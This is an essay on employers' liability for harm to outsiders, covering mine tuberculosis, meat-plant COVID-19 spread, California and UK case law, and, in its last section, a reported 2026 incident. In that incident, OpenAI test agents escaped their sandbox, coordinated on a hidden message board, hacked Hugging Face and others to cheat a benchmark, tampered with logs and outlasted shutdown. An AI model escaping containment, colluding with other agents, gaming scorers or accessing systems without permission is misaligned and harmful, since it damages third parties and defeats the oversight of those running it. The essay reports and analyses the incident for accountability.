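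It is harder to measure how much tuberculosis the mines cause elsewhere. In 2011, Stuckler and colleagues compared countries in sub-Saharan Africa and found that those with more mining tended to have more tuberculosis, even after adjustment for economic and other differences. Comparisons between countries cannot show who infected whom, and countries with large mining industries may also have more migration, crowded towns or HIV for reasons that the available statistics measure poorly. National figures also cannot separate infections that miners pass on today from the effects of a century of mining. The gold mines around Johannesburg already employed more than 200,000 people in 1910, and historians consider them central to the early spread of tuberculosis across southern Africa.

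Chang, Chihota and colleagues (2018), in *Small contribution of gold mines to the ongoing tuberculosis epidemic*, estimated the mines' present contribution by modelling contact between miners, people living near the mines, people in the rural districts that supply much of the labour, and everyone else in South Africa. Miners accounted for 4.1% of the country's new infections (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 5.8%), more than four times their share of the population in the model but still a small part of the national epidemic. People living near the mines accounted for another 5.0%, and people in the labour-supplying districts for 9.0%.

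These figures may understate the mines' influence. Chang and colleagues left out everyone living abroad, although more than two-fifths of the miners came from other countries. Their estimates for a single year also attribute each infection only to the person who directly transmitted it. If a retired miner infects his sister in the Eastern Cape and she infects a neighbour, neither infection counts towards the miners' 4.1%. The confidence interval is too narrow because the researchers varied only two of the model's assumptions to calculate it.

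In the same model, about 94% of the infection risk in gold-mining communities comes from people within those communities. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, 30 infections a month came into the workplace from the town. A company that reduced transmission underground would considerably lower its miners' risk of infection, and so the risk that they infect their families, even if the national rate barely moved.

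### The 2019 settlement

In 2019 a group of gold-mining companies agreed to pay 5 billion rand, about $350 million, to settle a class action over silicosis and tuberculosis linked to mining. Current miners, former miners and the dependants of miners who had died could claim. According to Knight and colleagues (2020), a new body, the Tshiamiso Trust, was to examine claimants and pay compensation over the following 12 years.

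Nobody knew how many people would qualify. Estimates for the settlement and a separate state compensation scheme ran to hundreds of thousands. If 200,000 people qualified under the settlement and shared the money, the average payment would be 25,000 rand, or about $1,750.

The settlement treats tuberculosis mainly as an injury to workers. A miner's widow can claim for his death, but a wife or child who caught tuberculosis from a miner cannot claim for their own illness. Such a claim would be hard to prove, because a miner's wife could have caught tuberculosis from a neighbour or on a bus, whereas silicosis in a former gold miner almost certainly comes from the dust he breathed at work. Because the companies settled, no court decided how much of the miners' tuberculosis they were liable for, or whether they owed the families anything.

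International donors have paid for some of the help that families receive. The Global Fund, which also financed the extension of the Obuasi malaria programme, committed $300 million to screening miners, former miners and their families in ten southern African countries and treating infections that could still spread. Knight and colleagues report this programme alongside the companies' settlement, a similar sum that compensates people for past work in the mines.

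### HIV treatment and who pays for it

Treating miners for HIV also protects people who do not have it. Antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus, reduce the risk of tuberculosis by about 65%, and a miner who avoids tuberculosis cannot pass it to his coworkers. Vynnycky and colleagues estimated that giving the drugs to 80% of miners with HIV would cut new tuberculosis cases by about 30%. Treatment also makes miners much less likely to pass HIV to their partners, including those who live hundreds of kilometres away.

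All three companies in the Thibela trial provided free HIV care to their employees, according to Lewis and colleagues, but only 2.7% of miners surveyed when the trial began reported ever having taken HIV drugs, although more than a quarter of the workforce probably had HIV. Some would not yet have been ill enough to qualify for treatment under the rules of the time, and others may not have wanted to tell an interviewer they had taken the drugs. The trade unions had asked the researchers not to test for HIV. Miners' mistrust of their employers also led the researchers to run the trial separately from the mines' own health services, Dowdy and colleagues write, which made it harder to offer the programme to everyone. Workers who fear that their employer will learn their test results may avoid a company clinic even if it is free and close to work.

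HIV costs a company money even if the company treats nobody. Sick employees miss shifts and need hospital care, and the company pays benefits to those who leave and trains their replacements. In 2015, Meyer-Rath and colleagues modelled these costs for a South African mining company and compared them with the cost of antiretroviral treatment. They estimated that treatment saved the company money overall, mainly by reducing its spending on benefits and hospital care.

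Treating HIV saves a company money only if it would otherwise have to pay for untreated illness. Rosen and Simon reported in 2003 that firms were moving the costs of AIDS to households and the state by outsourcing jobs and reducing benefits. If a mine replaces an employee with a contractor who has no medical or death benefits, the family and the public clinic pay when the contractor falls ill. The mine then saves less by treating HIV, even though the illness costs society just as much. A company can therefore have sound financial reasons both to treat its permanent staff and to employ fewer of them.

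Contract workers made up about one in eight of the miners whose records the Thibela researchers considered for their main comparison. They worked at the same mines as employees and could join the programme, but Churchyard and colleagues had to leave them out of the main results because they got their health care elsewhere and the mines had incomplete records of their illnesses. When a company outsources work, it can stop paying for a worker's medical care while that worker still breathes the same air as its employees.

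## COVID-19 caught at work and carried home

The South African mining companies settled before any court decided whether they owed anything to relatives who caught tuberculosis from a miner. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American courts had to decide whether an employer owes a duty to the families of workers infected on the job. By then, researchers had estimated how many people in the surrounding towns might have caught the virus because of one industry's plants.

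### Infections around American meat plants

Slaughterhouses and meat-packing plants in the United States mostly kept working in the spring of 2020, and a federal order classed them as critical infrastructure. Hundreds of people may share a shift, standing close together in cold rooms. Some companies paid attendance bonuses, which gave sick workers a reason to come in. *COVID-19 Outbreak Among Employees at a Meat Processing Facility* (Steinberg, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) reports 929 confirmed cases at one South Dakota plant between 16 March and 25 April, about a quarter of the workforce. According to *Association between in situ ventilation and human-generated aerosol exposure in meatpacking plants*, at least 59,000 workers at major American plants caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic, and 269 died.

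In *Livestock Plants and COVID-19 Transmission*, Taylor, Boulos and Almond (2020) estimated how many cases there were beyond the plants. They compared recorded cases and deaths up to 21 July 2020 across the counties in the continental United States, 259 of which had at least one large plant. The 259 counties were more densely populated than the rest and had larger households and more Black and Hispanic residents, all of which were associated with higher rates of COVID-19. The researchers adjusted for these differences and for others such as income, health insurance, nursing homes, prisons and the date of the county's first case.

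After adjustment, each plant was associated with about 4 extra cases per 1,000 residents, against a baseline of 8, and about 0.07 extra deaths per 1,000, against a baseline of 0.2. Counties with any plants had 6 more cases and 0.1 more deaths per 1,000 than counties with none. Scaled up to the populations of the counties with plants, these estimates come to between 236,000 and 310,000 cases, or 6–8% of all US cases recorded by that date, and between 4,300 and 5,200 deaths, or 3–4% of the total.

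Most of these people did not work at the plants. To estimate the workers' share, Taylor and colleagues used a government count of infected plant workers in 26 states up to the end of May. Those workers made up 2.7% of all cases in their states. Applying that percentage to the July cases gives 35,635 workers, or 12–15% of the excess. Taylor and colleagues estimate that 7 to 8 other local people were infected for each worker, although their totals imply about 5.6 to 7.7. Adding infected workers from the other states would lower the ratio further. But if the plants became safer after May, fewer workers were infected than the calculation assumes, and the true ratio is higher.

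### Whether the plants caused the extra cases

Counties with meat plants may have had more COVID-19 for reasons that the adjustments missed. Taylor and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. In one, they matched each plant county with two similar counties that had no plant, and the estimates barely changed. In another, they used the value of each county's livestock sales in 1959 to predict where plants are today, since meat companies build near livestock. Sales from 1959 are unlikely to affect a new virus except through the plants, so a link between those sales and COVID-19 suggests that the plants contributed to its spread. This method mostly gave larger estimates than the main one. It would mislead if counties with high livestock sales in 1959 still differ from others in another way that helps the virus spread.

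The researchers also studied the effects of temporary plant closures in the 26 counties where they could date them. The closures lasted nine days on average. Three to four weeks later, cases in those counties were growing more slowly than in counties without plants. But plants tended to close when local cases were rising fastest, and a sudden rise often falls back without any intervention. The researchers also could not tell whether the closures themselves helped or whether plants reopened with better precautions.

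The association came mainly from plants that process more than 10 million pounds of meat a month. Smaller plants generally showed no clear link. Some poultry plants had permission to run their lines at 175 birds a minute, above the usual limit of 140. Faster lines can put workers closer together and make it harder to keep a mask on. The rise in cases in counties with these plants was about double that in counties with other poultry plants, though this estimate is less precise. If it is right, managers' and regulators' decisions about line speed affected people who had never been inside the plant.

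Taylor and colleagues avoid saying that the plants caused the cases, because plants were not assigned to counties at random. Their national estimate is also high compared with the cases health officials traced in Kansas. By 20 July, the state had linked 3,200 of its 23,300 cases, or 14%, to meat-packing. That is about 23 times the industry's share of the state's population, while the national estimate is 40 to 53 times the industry's share of the US population. Contact tracing in Kansas was short of staff and would have missed cases further down the chain of infection, which may explain the gap. The national estimate could also be too high. When the researchers transformed the data to reduce the influence of counties with extreme rates, the association remained but was smaller.

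The figures describe only the first months of the pandemic. In UC Davis' *Meatpacking Plants Increased COVID-19 Cases in US Counties*, Tina Saitone, an economist who led another study of the industry, says that cases around the plants rose early on but that infection rates later matched those in counties without plants, partly because the plants had introduced measures to protect their employees. These measures probably protected the neighbours as well.

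### The Kuciemba case

Robert Kuciemba started work for Victory Woodworks at a San Francisco building site on 6 May 2020. A week earlier, the city's health officer had ordered construction firms to screen workers for symptoms every day, keep them apart where the work allowed and send infected workers away at once. Robert and his wife Corby say that about two months later Victory ignored the order and brought in workers from another site, where they may have been exposed to the virus. Robert had to work close to them and became infected, and Corby caught the virus from him. She spent several weeks in hospital, at one point on a respirator.

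The couple sued, and a federal court dismissed the case before trial. The appeal therefore concerned whether Corby would have a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true, and no court has established that it is. The federal appeals court certified two questions to the California Supreme Court, meaning that it asked the state court to settle points of state law:

- If an employee catches COVID-19 at work and infects a spouse, does the workers' compensation system bar the spouse's negligence claim?
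- Does an employer owe employees' household members a duty of care to prevent the spread of COVID-19?

Justice Corrigan (2023), writing for a unanimous court in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.*, answered no to both questions. Corby's claim failed because of the second answer, although the first would have allowed it to proceed.

Under workers' compensation, an employer pays for injuries at work whether or not it was at fault, and in exchange the employee gives up the right to sue for more. This bar also covers relatives whose claims derive from the employee's injury, such as a wife suing over the loss of her injured husband's companionship. Victory argued that Corby's claim was of this kind, since she would not have fallen ill if Robert had not. Corrigan rejected the argument because Corby did not have to prove that Robert was injured at all. Her claim would have been the same if he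 had carried the virus home without feeling ill. She had never been party to the exchange between employer and employee, so it could not take away her right to sue.

The court based its analysis of the duty of care on a California statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Victory objected that it had no relationship with Corby. Corrigan replied that a special relationship matters when a defendant has merely failed to protect someone from a danger that others created, as when a student attacks a classmate. Victory had allegedly increased the danger itself by moving exposed workers onto the site. It did not matter that the virus came from elsewhere or that Robert passed it on.

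The court also found it foreseeable that workers who caught the virus on the job would go home and could infect their households. By late spring 2020 it was common knowledge that the virus was highly contagious, and the health order told construction firms how to limit its spread. Victory did not dispute that this factor favoured a duty.

California courts can still make an exception to the general duty for a category of cases if public policy clearly supports it. Corrigan made one for these cases, mainly because of the burden she expected liability to place on employers and courts. Every employer in the state could become a defendant, and there would be millions of potential claimants even if only household members could sue. Each case would depend on facts such as who had met whom and who had worn a mask, so judges could rarely dismiss weak claims early. Some firms might close or work so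 cautiously that essential services slowed down.

Courts applying the law of three other states had already reached the same result. In the Maryland case, a flight attendant caught the virus after her airline required her to attend training in person, and her husband died of it. The court thought most of the relevant factors favoured a duty but declined to impose one because it would expose employers to so many claims. A court applying Wisconsin law saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed one. Wisconsin's legislature had by then shielded businesses from liability over COVID-19. A similar bill had failed in California, but Corrigan declined to draw any conclusion from that failure.

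### Asbestos on work clothes

Seven years earlier, the same court had allowed very similar claims over asbestos. In the 1970s Johnny Kesner spent about three nights a week at the home of his uncle, who worked in a brake shoe factory. They roughhoused while the uncle was still in his work clothes. Lynne Haver lived with a railway worker who came home with asbestos on his body and clothing. Kesner and Haver both later died of mesothelioma, a rare cancer closely associated with asbestos.

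In *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County*, Justice Liu (2016) wrote for the court that firms using asbestos had a duty to take reasonable care to stop workers carrying it home to their households. Federal rules from 1972 already required employers to provide special clothing, changing rooms and separate lockers, and to warn whoever washed the clothes. As early as 1965, medical researchers had reported fatal cases among people whose only exposure was living with an asbestos worker.

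Liu limited the duty to people who live with the worker. The companies had warned that if a wife could sue, then so could babysitters, neighbours and fellow bus passengers. Liu thought this was a good reason to limit the duty, but not to refuse every claim. Household members are in close contact with the worker for years, so they are the most likely to have a genuine case. He accepted that the limit would exclude some people who had been harmed, such as a regular carpool companion.

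The ruling was unusual. Most courts that had considered the issue had refused to recognise such a duty, according to *California's Latest Litigation Invitation* (Cutting, 2017), a law firm article critical of the decision.

Both California decisions weighed the same seven factors, which come from a 1968 case, *Rowland v. Christian*.

| Factor | Asbestos (*Kesner*) | COVID-19 (*Kuciemba*) |
|---|---|---|
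| Foreseeability of the harm | Favours a duty | Favours a duty |
| Certainty that the claimant was injured | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Closeness of the conduct to the injury | Favours a duty | Slightly favours a duty |
| Moral blame | Favours a duty | Favours a duty |
| Preventing future harm | Favours a duty | Mixed, or slightly against |
| Burden on firms and the community | Calls for a household limit | Against a duty, and decisive |
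| Availability of insurance | No reason to refuse a duty | No firm conclusion |

Justices Liu, Corrigan and Kruger joined the court's opinion in both cases, so a change of judges does not explain the different results.

### How far the virus differs from asbestos

Corrigan calls the breadth of the proposed duty the most important difference. Relatively few companies used asbestos, and few of the people exposed to it at home develop mesothelioma. The livestock study supports her point about numbers, since its estimate implies roughly 200,000 to 274,000 cases among people outside the plants in under five months of widespread infection, and meat-packing is only one industry.

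Far more people are infected than could prove negligence. The court was worried about the cost of sorting good claims from bad ones, which falls on careful employers too. That cost is real, but under a rule based on it, the more people a hazard can reach, the weaker the case for letting any one of them sue, even though a hazard that reaches more people usually does more harm.

The household limit would also have worked less well for COVID-19 than for asbestos. Asbestos disease in relatives usually takes long and repeated contact, so a household limit covers most of the people at serious risk. The virus can spread in 15 minutes, and Corrigan thought a household limit would arbitrarily exclude a larger share of the victims. That makes the limit less fair than it was for asbestos, but having no duty at all leaves even more victims without a claim, so the case for no duty has to rest on the burden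 of litigation.

The difficulty of proving the source of an infection is a stronger ground. An American claimant normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Taylor and colleagues found that cases were 51–75% higher in counties with a plant. Even if the plants caused all of that increase, they would account for only 34–43% of cases in a typical plant county (0.51 ÷ 1.51 and 0.75 ÷ 1.75), so a randomly chosen infected resident would probably have caught the virus anyway. The plants could therefore have caused many infections even though almost nobody in the general population could prove that a plant caused theirs.

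A worker's wife would have better evidence than a random resident. If a quarter of her husband's colleagues had tested positive within six weeks, as in South Dakota, and she had barely left the house, a jury could reasonably conclude that the virus came from the plant. The source would be much harder to establish at a building site where several contractors work side by side. The court had to choose one rule for all these cases, and it chose the rule that suits those where the source is hard to establish.

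Asbestos cases were also hard to prove. The disease appears decades after exposure, and the defendants in *Kesner* complained about lost records, fading memories and claimants who might have breathed asbestos at their own jobs. Liu left those problems to juries. Corrigan could have done the same, though juries would have faced far more cases and a virus that people could also catch at the supermarket.

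The court treats employers' control as a reason both for and against a duty. Corrigan accepts that employers know more than anyone else about infections in their workforce and have the most control over conditions on site, which favours a duty. But she counts it against a duty that they cannot make workers wear masks properly or avoid crowds after work. This second point is weak, since negligence law requires only reasonable care in what a firm does control. Victory did control whether to move exposed workers to Robert's site, and the complaint was about that decision. The results on line speeds and later precautions also suggest that what happens inside a plant considerably affects infection outside it.

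The argument about essential services depends on which costs count. In *Kesner*, Liu wrote that the cost of taking care matters most, because the expense of compensating people a firm harms should not by itself free the firm from a duty. Showers and lockers protected both workers and their families, so the duty to families added little to the cost. The same is largely true of ventilation, distancing and daily screening. Corrigan acknowledges that employers may already have to take such precautions for their staff, but gives more weight to the costs of litigation and excessive caution. An employer that follows every rule will still have some infections and could be sued over them.

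She calls the danger that firms would shut down hypothetical, and the opinion has no data on it. The meat plant closures offer some indirect evidence of the danger. When outbreaks forced plants to close, shortages and higher prices followed, because 12 plants produced more than half of the country's beef and another 12 more than half of its pork. If fear of lawsuits had kept such plants shut for longer, people far away would have felt the effects. This reasoning is weaker for a business that few people depend on, but the exception covers every private employer.

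The court could have adopted a narrower rule, recognising a duty only where an employer had broken a public health order, as Victory allegedly had. Firms that followed the order would then have had a clear defence, although claimants would still have needed to trace the infection. The appeals court had not asked whether the order itself could create such a duty, and Corrigan expressed no opinion on that question. She also wrote that the balance might be different in future, as conditions around the virus changed.

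### Occupational and everyday risk

While *Kuciemba* was about who can sue, the U.S. Supreme Court's *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) was about how much a safety regulator can require of employers when a risk exists both at work and elsewhere. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, issued an emergency rule for employers with at least 100 staff, who together employed about 84 million people. It required them to have each worker either get vaccinated or take a weekly test and wear a mask at work. Business groups and several states challenged the rule, and in January 2022 the Court blocked it by six votes to three while the challenges continued.

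The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over occupational hazards, not public health in general. COVID-19 spreads in homes, schools and sports stadiums as well as at work, and the majority called it a "universal risk", comparable to crime or air pollution. It reasoned that if OSHA could regulate any danger people face during working hours, its authority would extend to most of daily life. It added that workers cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day, so the rule would also affect their lives outside work. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *The Supreme Court Update* (2022), three of these justices also argued in a separate opinion that Congress had not clearly given OSHA power over questions of such national importance, and that the Constitution might not have allowed Congress to do so.

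Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented. The statute tells OSHA to protect employees from grave danger caused by new hazards, and they thought a virus that had killed almost a million Americans plainly qualified. They noted that OSHA already regulates fire, faulty wiring and blocked exits, although these also endanger people in hotels and at home. Workers usually cannot choose whom they share a room with or for how long, so they have little power to protect themselves. The dissenters thought the decision belonged to the agency with expertise in workplace safety.

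The dissenters are right that a hazard does not stop being occupational because it also exists elsewhere. But the majority said OSHA could still regulate COVID-19 where a job or workplace creates a special danger, for example in laboratories that handle the virus or in particularly crowded or cramped conditions. A meat plant would be an obvious candidate. The majority's main complaint was that the rule treated a lifeguard and a meat-packer alike. It would be more useful to ask how much a particular job adds to a risk than whether the risk is universal.

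A rule for crowded plants would also have protected workers' families and neighbours, because fewer workers would have brought the virus home. But under the American statute, a regulator has to justify a rule by the danger to staff, so it may require less than it would if it also counted the much larger number of infections outside the plants.

### The British duty to people outside the firm

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives employers a safety duty towards people they do not employ. Breaking this duty is a criminal offence. Once prosecutors show that the employer exposed such people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

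In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal considered what counts as exposure to a risk. The water in the air-conditioning cooling towers at the museum, in central London, contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. Such towers can release fine droplets that drift into nearby streets, where passers-by may breathe them in. Prosecutors argued that the museum had not maintained the system properly and had put the public at risk.

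The trustees replied that nobody had shown that the bacteria had escaped from the towers or that anyone had inhaled them. The court rejected this defence and upheld the conviction, reading "risk" in its ordinary sense as the possibility of danger. Because the Act is meant to prevent injuries, prosecutors did not have to show that the bacteria had reached the street or wait for someone to fall ill.

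The ruling removes the problem of proof that troubled the California court. A prosecutor under section 3 does not need to trace an infection from one person to another, because the offence is creating the risk. One prosecution can also deal with a danger to thousands of passers-by, whereas private claims would require a separate inquiry into each illness.

It is less certain that section 3 would cover someone in Corby Kuciemba's position. The bacteria at the museum grew in the museum's own equipment, while workers brought the virus to the building site and Corby's husband carried it home. The risk has to arise from the way the employer conducts its business. Moving exposed workers between sites in breach of a health order looks like part of that conduct, and an infected spouse is an obvious result. An employer could answer that the household faced the same virus everywhere else, and that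 the employer could not control what happened in the home. The Science Museum case does not settle how much a business must add to a risk that already surrounds everyone.

### Harm without a private claim

Section 3 also gives the people it protects no right to compensation, because under section 47 of the same Act a breach of the duty does not by itself allow anyone to bring a civil claim. A passer-by who caught Legionnaires' disease from a cooling tower would have to sue on some other ground, usually negligence, and prove where the infection came from. Britain therefore leaves enforcement of this public duty to inspectors and criminal courts. California generally recognises a duty to outsiders that they can enforce by suing, but has removed it for COVID-19 that an employee spreads to their household.

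In both places, a firm can foreseeably contribute to someone's illness without owing that person any money, but this does not mean the firm behaved acceptably. In *Kuciemba*, the court thought moral blame weighed in favour of a duty, and it never found that Victory had taken reasonable care. It refused the claim because of what allowing all such claims would do to other employers, the courts and the public. A firm that measures the harm it does to outsiders only by its legal liability would leave out Corby's weeks in hospital.

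Without private claims, the pressure on a firm to protect households has to come from its duties to staff and from public authorities. Duties to staff protect households indirectly, since a worker who avoids infection cannot take it home. They give firms good reason to adopt measures such as ventilation, which help everyone, but little reason to adopt measures that mainly help outsiders, such as paying a worker to isolate away from an elderly parent. San Francisco's order specified exactly what construction firms had to do, but an order protects people only if someone checks that firms comply, and inspectors cannot visit every site.

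Another possibility would be to compensate household members without proof of fault. Workers' compensation, which Robert sought for his own infection, already works this way, but it covers only the worker. Extending it to spouses would avoid disputes over whether the employer was careless, though somebody would still have to decide which infections came from work. Under *Kuciemba*, an employer in Victory's position can owe benefits to a worker infected on the job and nothing to his wife, even if she was much more seriously ill.

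## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running the test for its own purposes. The model most responsible was a research prototype that no customer was using and that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face was a third party to the test, much as Corby Kuciemba was to her husband's building site, but it ended up with far better evidence than she had of where the harm came from.

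### The test and the early warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards are needed to stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off, because a model that refuses to hack would score badly even if it could hack well. The test is very hard, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

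There had been signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board, and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the company's disclosures. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. The security team made partial repairs, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board.

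After the restart, agents again got out of their test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where more than 18 million developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to go there. While working, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but added that the goal was to find a solution. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

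### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, as KQED reports. It announced the attack on 16 July. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still did not know whose model was behind them, according to Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*

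The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. It shut down the research models on 23 July, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

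Hugging Face protected itself without OpenAI's help, but it needed OpenAI to tell it who the attacker was. A company with weaker security might not have noticed the break-in until OpenAI contacted it.

### The scale of the attack and the motive

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the independent findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had set each one to work separately. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

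The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and within four hours they had found a way to do so on any of its tasks. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the results, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, the published version of the test checks both that an agent has the right answer and that it got there in the intended way. Most of the agents already had the answer, but their messages show that they expected to fail the second check. OpenAI's own scorer did not include that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

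All the evidence suggests that the agents broke into Hugging Face only to get help with the test. That is somewhat reassuring about the models, but it made little difference to Hugging Face, which had to investigate and repair its systems as it would after any other attack. Weil points out that the agents' narrow goal was the only barrier left once OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards and the agents had got out.

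Three researchers spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for the independent investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the week in which OpenAI had not yet recognised its own agents. The researchers also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned remedies. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but most of what outsiders know about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI.

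### What third parties lost

Hugging Face suffered the most serious break-in that OpenAI has found, but other organisations were affected too.

| Third party | What the agents did | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and credentials | Some private test data became public, and the company faced a potentially costly cleanup |
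| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Took control of an application | The agents found nothing useful but gained a base for later attacks |
| Holders of four accounts on four other services | Used two accounts to support the attack and read the contents of the other two | Strangers used or read their accounts, with no sign of wider damage to the services |
| Australian government websites (alleged) | Accessed data that was not public, in June 2026 | Loss of confidentiality |
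| Public wikis and similar sites | Posted messages to other agents | Altered pages that somebody may have to clean up |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's own accounts. The Australian case is an allegation in a lawsuit by the state of California, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The last row comes from MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, which also cites newspaper reports that the agents' activity affected the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

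OpenAI informed these organisations in stages. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was contacting the services whose accounts the agents had used. It had also told another company about a flaw in that company's software, which helps everyone else who uses it. On 25 September it said it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments and universities. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the number had passed 100 by early October. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data on its models' activity and expected this to take months.

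These delays matter because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords, warn the people whose data it holds or claim compensation. If California's account is right, the agents were in the Australian websites about three months before OpenAI announced its wider round of notices. Some delay is hard to avoid when a company has to search so much data, and a hasty notice could be wrong. But only OpenAI had the records, so most of the third parties could do little until OpenAI had searched them.

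OpenAI generally does not name the organisations it notifies and lets them decide whether to go public. This protects them from embarrassment and copycat attacks. It also means that people whose records were on an organisation's systems will find out only if the organisation chooses, or is legally required, to tell them.

### Tests at Anthropic and Meta

Other developers reported similar break-ins. Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests since April. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured, and a malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 systems. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for developers. According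 to the Indian Express, Meta said Irregular had set up the test wrongly and accidentally given the model internet access.

A model that has internet access by mistake does not have to escape from its test environment. Checking the settings before the test began could have prevented this kind of accident, and that is much easier than building an environment that a skilled hacker cannot leave. In this respect, Anthropic and Meta may have less of an excuse than OpenAI, even though the attack on Hugging Face was larger.

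The Meta case also raises the question of who was in charge, because Meta trained the model but Irregular set up the test. A company that suffered a break-in could sue both, and each could then try to recover the money from the other. Outside evaluators are useful because they are less likely than a developer to overlook a model's faults. But if a developer could avoid responsibility by hiring one, it would have a reason to outsource its riskiest tests, much as a mine can reduce its medical bills by using contractors.

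### Who is liable for an agent's actions

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable for the damage. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and instructed them carefully. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains that the doctrine does not cover AI agents. The law does not treat an AI system as an employee, or as a person who can owe anyone a duty, so the agent has committed no wrong for which its developer could be vicariously liable.

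Weil compares the agents to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if he breaks a customer's arm while throwing him out, but not if he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The break-in at Hugging Face was more like the first case, because the agents were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set as their goal, though by means that broke its rules. If the law treated AI systems as it treats people, OpenAI would probably be liable. But current law gives the victim a weaker claim when a company uses software for a job than when it uses a person.

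The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer "intentionally" without permission. If an employee had written that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, that would be strong evidence of intent, but the same words from an agent do not show what anyone at OpenAI intended. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in by itself. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under this law against Perplexity, whose AI agents had accessed Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were working for human users, so the ruling does not settle how the law applies when no person asked for the access.

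A criminal case would be harder still. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says prosecutors would have to show that the company was at least reckless, by which he means it was substantially certain the crime would happen and went ahead anyway.

Negligence is therefore the most likely basis for a private claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless about a foreseeable harm and that this carelessness caused its losses. Causation would be much easier to prove than in the COVID-19 cases, because OpenAI has identified its own agents and published a timeline of what they did. A court would also have less reason to fear a flood of claims, since OpenAI has notified a little over 100 organisations, compared with the millions of potential claimants in *Kuciemba*.

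It would be harder to show that OpenAI had been careless. There is no settled standard of care for testing an advanced AI model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Weil doubted that a court would find it unreasonable to relax the safeguards, because developers need to know what their models can do. He wrote this in July, before OpenAI published its account of the earlier warnings. A claimant could now focus on the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after the company discovered that agents controlled one of its internal systems.

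OpenAI also provided a second argument against itself when its technical report concluded that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that make a model refuse, because they would have spoiled the measurement. An alarm that alerted staff without interrupting the agents would not necessarily have done so. If such an alarm was available and easy to use, a court could reasonably expect OpenAI to have used it.

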